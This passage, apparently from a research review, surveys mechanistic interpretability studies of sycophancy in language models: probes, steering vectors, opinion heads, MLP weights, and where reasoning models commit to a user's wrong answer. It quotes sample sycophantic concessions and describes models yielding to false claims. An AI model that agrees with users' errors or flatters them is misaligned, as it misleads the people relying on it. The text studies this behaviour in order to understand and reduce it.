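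Pandey also trained two models against sycophancy, using 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Half of the prompts contained a correct opinion, so that the models would not learn to disagree with everything. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on opinions worked about as well on isolated statements as it had before, and its AUROC changed by at most 0.026. Training on randomly shuffled preferences changed the AUROC even less.

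This shows that a model can become much less sycophantic while keeping its error signal, but not that the cause of the original agreement also survived. To test that, researchers would have to measure the opinion heads before and after the same training.

They would also have to check that the model still accepts good corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds that reducing unjustified agreement often also reduces justified changes of mind, and that the two rely on overlapping heads and neurons. Weakening the opinion heads could have the same effect, since they would presumably carry a user's correct answer as readily as a wrong one.

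## Is sycophancy one mechanism or several?

Different types of sycophancy could share a mechanism in three senses. They might depend on the same parts of the model, they might shift the residual stream in the same direction, or one intervention might reduce all of them. Testing only one of these does not settle the other two.

Two behaviours can share a part of the model without sharing a direction, and a single intervention can stop both even when they share neither. Suppose one head writes the vector (1, 0) when the model is about to agree with a false claim and (0, 1) when it is about to flatter the user. The behaviours share a head, but their directions are perpendicular. Zeroing the head stops both, while subtracting (1, 0) stops only the false agreement. Now suppose that two separate heads write the two vectors. The behaviours no longer share a part or a direction, but subtracting (1,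 1) stops both. Pandey reports a real case of the first kind, in which agreement with opinions reuses the heads for factual sycophancy but writes in a perpendicular direction.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compares sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In one example, the user says "I believe 18-12 = 5" and asks for the answer. A model that replies "5" is agreeing sycophantically. If the user had said 6, replying "6" would be genuine agreement. Either reply would also count as praise if it included "You are brilliant". The researchers varied correctness and praise independently, using arithmetic and eight sets of simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally.

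For each behaviour, they computed a direction in the residual stream:

w = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

In early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular (0.07), though they became moderately similar again from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

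The researchers then steered the models by adding or subtracting each direction. The table shows how much the targeted behaviour changed, in percentage points averaged over layers, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.63 (1.02) | 8.67 (0.40) | 9.34 (0.42) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.40 (1.51) | 4.13 (0.24) | 3.86 (0.00) |
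| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.09 (0.55) | 7.55 (2.20) | 38.75 (7.89) |

This is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement. However, the models almost never agreed sycophantically on these easy questions, so steering could only increase that behaviour. The results show that the direction can produce sycophantic agreement, but not that a model's ordinary sycophancy depends on it.

The effects were smaller or less selective in more realistic tests. One test used questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that there is a secret military base under Denver's airport. In that test, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. In conversations of up to five turns, the same steering made Qwen3-30B give way only 0.26 turns earlier on average.

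The split between sycophantic and genuine agreement is harder to interpret, because a single agreement mechanism could also produce it. Suppose the model has one feature for agreeing with the user and another for whether its reply is true:

| Reply | Agrees with the user | Is true |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | +1 | +1 |
| Sycophantic agreement | +1 | −1 |
| Correct disagreement | −1 | +1 |
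| Incorrect disagreement | −1 | −1 |

If all four kinds of reply are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives (4/3, 4/3) for genuine agreement and (4/3, −4/3) for sycophantic agreement, which are perpendicular. In early layers, where the model may not yet have computed the truth feature, both directions would be (4/3, 0). One agreement feature, with a truth feature added in later layers, would therefore produce the observed change from 0.99 to almost zero.

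It would also make steering selective. Adding (1, −1) pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. Both pushes favour agreeing when the user is wrong, but they cancel out when the user is right. The experiments show that the model treats true and false agreement differently, but it may still have only one mechanism for agreeing.

### Facts and opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) splits agreement by topic instead. It borrows the double dissociation test from neuropsychology, in which two processes count as distinct if either can be impaired while the other stays intact.

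In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion. Another model wrote the assistant's first reply, which corrects the claim or resists the opinion. The user then objects with a stock phrase such as "That's plain wrong", and the model under test gives way or holds its position. The researchers trained probes and built steering vectors on one type of conversation, then tested them on the other. The table gives each probe's AUROC and the largest change in the sycophancy rate from steering, in percentage points.

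| Model and type tested | Probe from same type | Probe from other type | Steering from same type | Steering from other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, the steering vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 and worked almost interchangeably. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and each vector worked much better on its own type of sycophancy. The number of mechanisms may therefore differ between models, at least if a mechanism means a direction. The separation in Llama is incomplete, though, because the opinion vector still had half the effect of the factual vector on factual sycophancy.

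Gemma's shared direction may partly reflect wording. Its concessions often use similar phrases, such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and "You're right to push back". A classifier given only the text scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as well as the probes. For Llama, the text classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, so Llama's activations contained somewhat more information than the words.

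The distinction had a modest practical benefit. A single combined vector could lower Llama's sycophancy rate to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before too many replies became unclear. Applying the two vectors separately, each with its own strength, lowered the rates to 9% and 7%. These conversations all use bare objections, which involve partly different heads than a stated answer such as "hydrogen", so the result may not apply to the helium example.

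### Three modes of agreeing

People may agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for analogues of these three modes in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and ran each with four system prompts, a persona for each mode and a neutral prompt. They then subtracted the neutral run's activations from those of each persona run to isolate the shift that the persona caused.

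From layer 14 onwards, probes identified the mode perfectly, while a language model that read the replies assigned only 57.8% of them to the right one of five conditions. But each mode had its own system prompt, so the probes may only have detected which instructions the probed model had received.

Jain and colleagues then removed the personas and used situations designed to induce each mode. Probes still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. This rules out the system prompt as the only explanation, but the situations also differ, so a probe could separate flattery from threatened conflict without detecting different ways of agreeing. They acknowledge that regularities in the text of the situations may explain the separation.

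According to the paper's abstract, the modes "rely on distinct attention circuitry", but in the results they largely share the same heads. The researchers tested 96 heads in six layers. Ablating 26 of them disrupted the warmth mode more than the other two, while no head was selective for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. The modes also shared one dominant direction and differed mainly in weaker ones. This looks more like variation within one mechanism than three separate mechanisms.

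The directions were sufficient to produce much of the behaviour but did not seem necessary for it. Adding each mode's eight main directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. To test necessity, the researchers removed the directions from a run with the persona and computed

(D_mode − D_random) / (D_layer − D_random)

Here D is the KL divergence from the unmodified predictions after removing the mode's directions, removing random directions or zeroing the whole layer. The result was below 7% for every mode.

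That figure measures divergence relative to zeroing a whole layer, not a fall in the rate of sycophancy. Zeroing a layer can severely damage a model's predictions, so even a small share of that damage could matter. If zeroing the layer caused a divergence of 10 and random directions caused none, 7% would be a divergence of 0.7, about enough to cut an answer's probability from 100% to 50%. Low scores fit the researchers' conclusion that the model represents each mode redundantly, but they don't show that removing the directions leaves sycophancy intact.

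### One weight matrix in ten models

The strongest claim for a single location comes from Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, who tested eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, Noël traced sycophancy to the dominant part of one MLP weight matrix. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input points along v, multiplies that by σ, and outputs u scaled by the product. The dominant terms are those with the largest σ. Shrinking them reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model, and strengthening them raised sycophancy on neutral prompts by 18 points.

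The intervention failed only in Mistral-7B. Noël had predicted this from the weights alone, because compliance seemed to be spread over many terms. Sixing Chen and colleagues also found that the user's opinion was spread over more heads in Mistral than in Llama.

However, a single location in each model doesn't imply a single mechanism for every type of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël's companion paper, describes the measure as a forced-choice rate, which cannot capture undeserved praise or overly gentle feedback. The dominant terms are also the ones the matrix amplifies most, so they may serve many other purposes. Strong compression affected other capabilities, although a suitable dose in Gemma-4-E2B both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

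*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) also links sycophancy to MLPs. It used probes on autoencoder features to select about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Training only those neurons reduced sycophancy. They came from several layers, so the mechanism is less concentrated than the one Noël describes.

These findings may be compatible with the evidence for attention heads. An MLP has no access to other token positions, so if it acts at the last position, attention heads must first move information about the user's opinion there. The heads and the MLP could then be successive steps in one mechanism.

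Suppose a model's score for helium is 2 higher than its score for hydrogen before the user gives an opinion. Opinion heads bring in a signal that reduces this lead by 1, and an MLP that detects the signal reduces it by another 2, so the model answers hydrogen. Without the heads, the MLP has no signal to detect and the lead stays at 2. Without the MLP, the lead falls only to 1. The model answers helium in both cases, so a researcher who tried only one removal might conclude that the removed component was the whole mechanism.

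Path patching from the opinion heads to the MLP could test this account. The MLP may instead just be a convenient place to suppress the behaviour. Similar caution applies to pinpoint tuning, where training random heads produced most of the benefit of training the selected ones. Results also vary with the method. Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy in MLP outputs, but steering those outputs worked less well than steering heads.

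### Why one direction can affect several types

Many researchers steer "sycophancy" with a single vector. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated finding such vectors for a range of character traits, by taking the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. It may seem surprising that one vector can control both praise and agreement if they have separate mechanisms.

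*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* explains this as a result of averaging. Suppose praise and false agreement have perpendicular directions p and a, each of length 1, and half the sycophantic examples show only praise while the other half show only false agreement. The difference in averages is then

w = ½p + ½a

This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both p and a, so subtracting it reduces both behaviours. The reduction shows only that the vector overlaps with both p and a.

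As with circuits, more than one direction can pass the same test, including directions derived without examples of sycophancy. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for roles such as "Skeptic", "Devil's Advocate" and "Judge" from a general library. On average, the vectors for these three roles had 68% of the effect of a targeted sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The researchers did use sycophancy data to choose how strongly to apply the vectors.

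Yang and colleagues also extract one direction per model, but they note that a difference in averages may not show that the model uses that direction. So they add the direction at different strengths and check whether the model's choices change. Even a direction that passes such a test may be a poor monitor of sycophancy. In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro compared a persona vector at layer 20 with a language model's ratings of deference while training a model by reinforcement learning. The two measures reliably disagreed about the same replies.

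### Sycophancy or agreement in general?

A vector that makes a model disagree more will reduce sycophancy even if it has nothing to do with deference. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for this by presenting both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B. The model is prompted to act as a friend in a casual conversation, and the user says, for example, that cats are better than dogs, or the reverse. A model that agrees with both sides is following the user, while one that agrees with only one side, such as that the Earth is round, has a stable view.

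Buchan built the steering vector by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. The vector reduced agreement on sycophantic topics by 89% and agreement with correct statements of well-established facts by 14%. Before steering, the model had accepted both kinds of statement about equally often (93% and 96%). A test using only false claims would have missed the drop in agreement with correct statements.

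The side effect also depended on the prompt. At half the steering strength, agreement with correct facts fell by 3% in the casual conversation, but by 30% when the prompt simply asked whether the model agreed. Without the casual framing, the model had almost no sycophancy to remove, agreeing with only 5% of the statements on the sycophantic topics.

The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces, but the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. The hypothetical features for agreement and truth would produce the same pattern. Averaging the two kinds of agreement cancels the truth feature and leaves a general direction for agreeing.

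The much larger effect on sycophantic topics still needs an explanation. Buchan suggests that the effects may diverge as the model generates its reply, or that individual heads encode a distinction that is hard to detect in the residual stream. A simpler possibility is that "yes" had a larger lead on factual questions. If "yes" leads "no" by 4 logits, the model agrees 98% of the time, and if it leads by 10, almost 100% of the time. A shift of 6 logits towards "no" lowers the first rate to 12% but the second only to 98%. The two kinds of question can therefore have similar agreement rates but very different leads, and the properties that Buchan compared, such as the size of the activations, would not reveal that difference.

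The main results come from one compressed model. The vector had much less effect in Mistral-7B, where agreement on sycophantic topics fell only from 96% to 85%.

### Agreement that builds up over long reasoning

In the helium example, the model chooses its answer in one token. A reasoning model may write many sentences first, and *Sycophantic Anchors* examines where in that text the model commits to the user's answer. The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science questions that the models usually answered correctly when asked neutrally.

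To find the important sentences, they restarted the reasoning 20 times just before each sentence and 20 times just after it. A sentence's importance is

accuracy when restarting before it − accuracy when restarting after it

A sentence's importance is the fraction of continuations that are correct before it minus the fraction that are correct after it. A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. For example, if 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 5 of 20 after it, its importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55.

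In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model's reasoning at first favours the right answer, but its fifth sentence mentions the destroyed village and leans towards the user's suggestion. The log ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the suggested answer falls from +5.4 to −2.4.

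In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic replies contained at least one strong anchor, but only 13% of the correct replies contained a comparable sentence committing the model to the right answer. The fuller version of *Sycophantic Anchors* reports that the sycophantic anchors were most common 5–15% of the way through the reasoning.

Across the four models, probes were 55–68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73–78% accurate at the anchor. The researchers conclude that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and is not determined by the prompt. However, every prompt contained a wrong suggestion, so opinion heads could have been active in all of them. If so, those heads would not help a probe distinguish sycophantic reasoning from correct reasoning. The model could therefore register the opinion early even though probe accuracy is low at the end of the prompt, as long as the outcome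 depends on what happens afterward.

A circuit found at one answer token could still explain part of this process. The same opinion heads might act each time the model writes a sentence about the options, making the user's answer a little more likely each time. But once the model has written "I'm leaning towards tidal waves", later heads can copy the wrong answer from the model's own text, so removing the opinion heads only at the final answer would come too late. Researchers could test this by removing the opinion heads throughout the reasoning, only before the anchor, or only at the answer. If the first two prevented the wrong answer and the third didn't, the one-token circuit would describe how the error starts but not how it reaches the answer.
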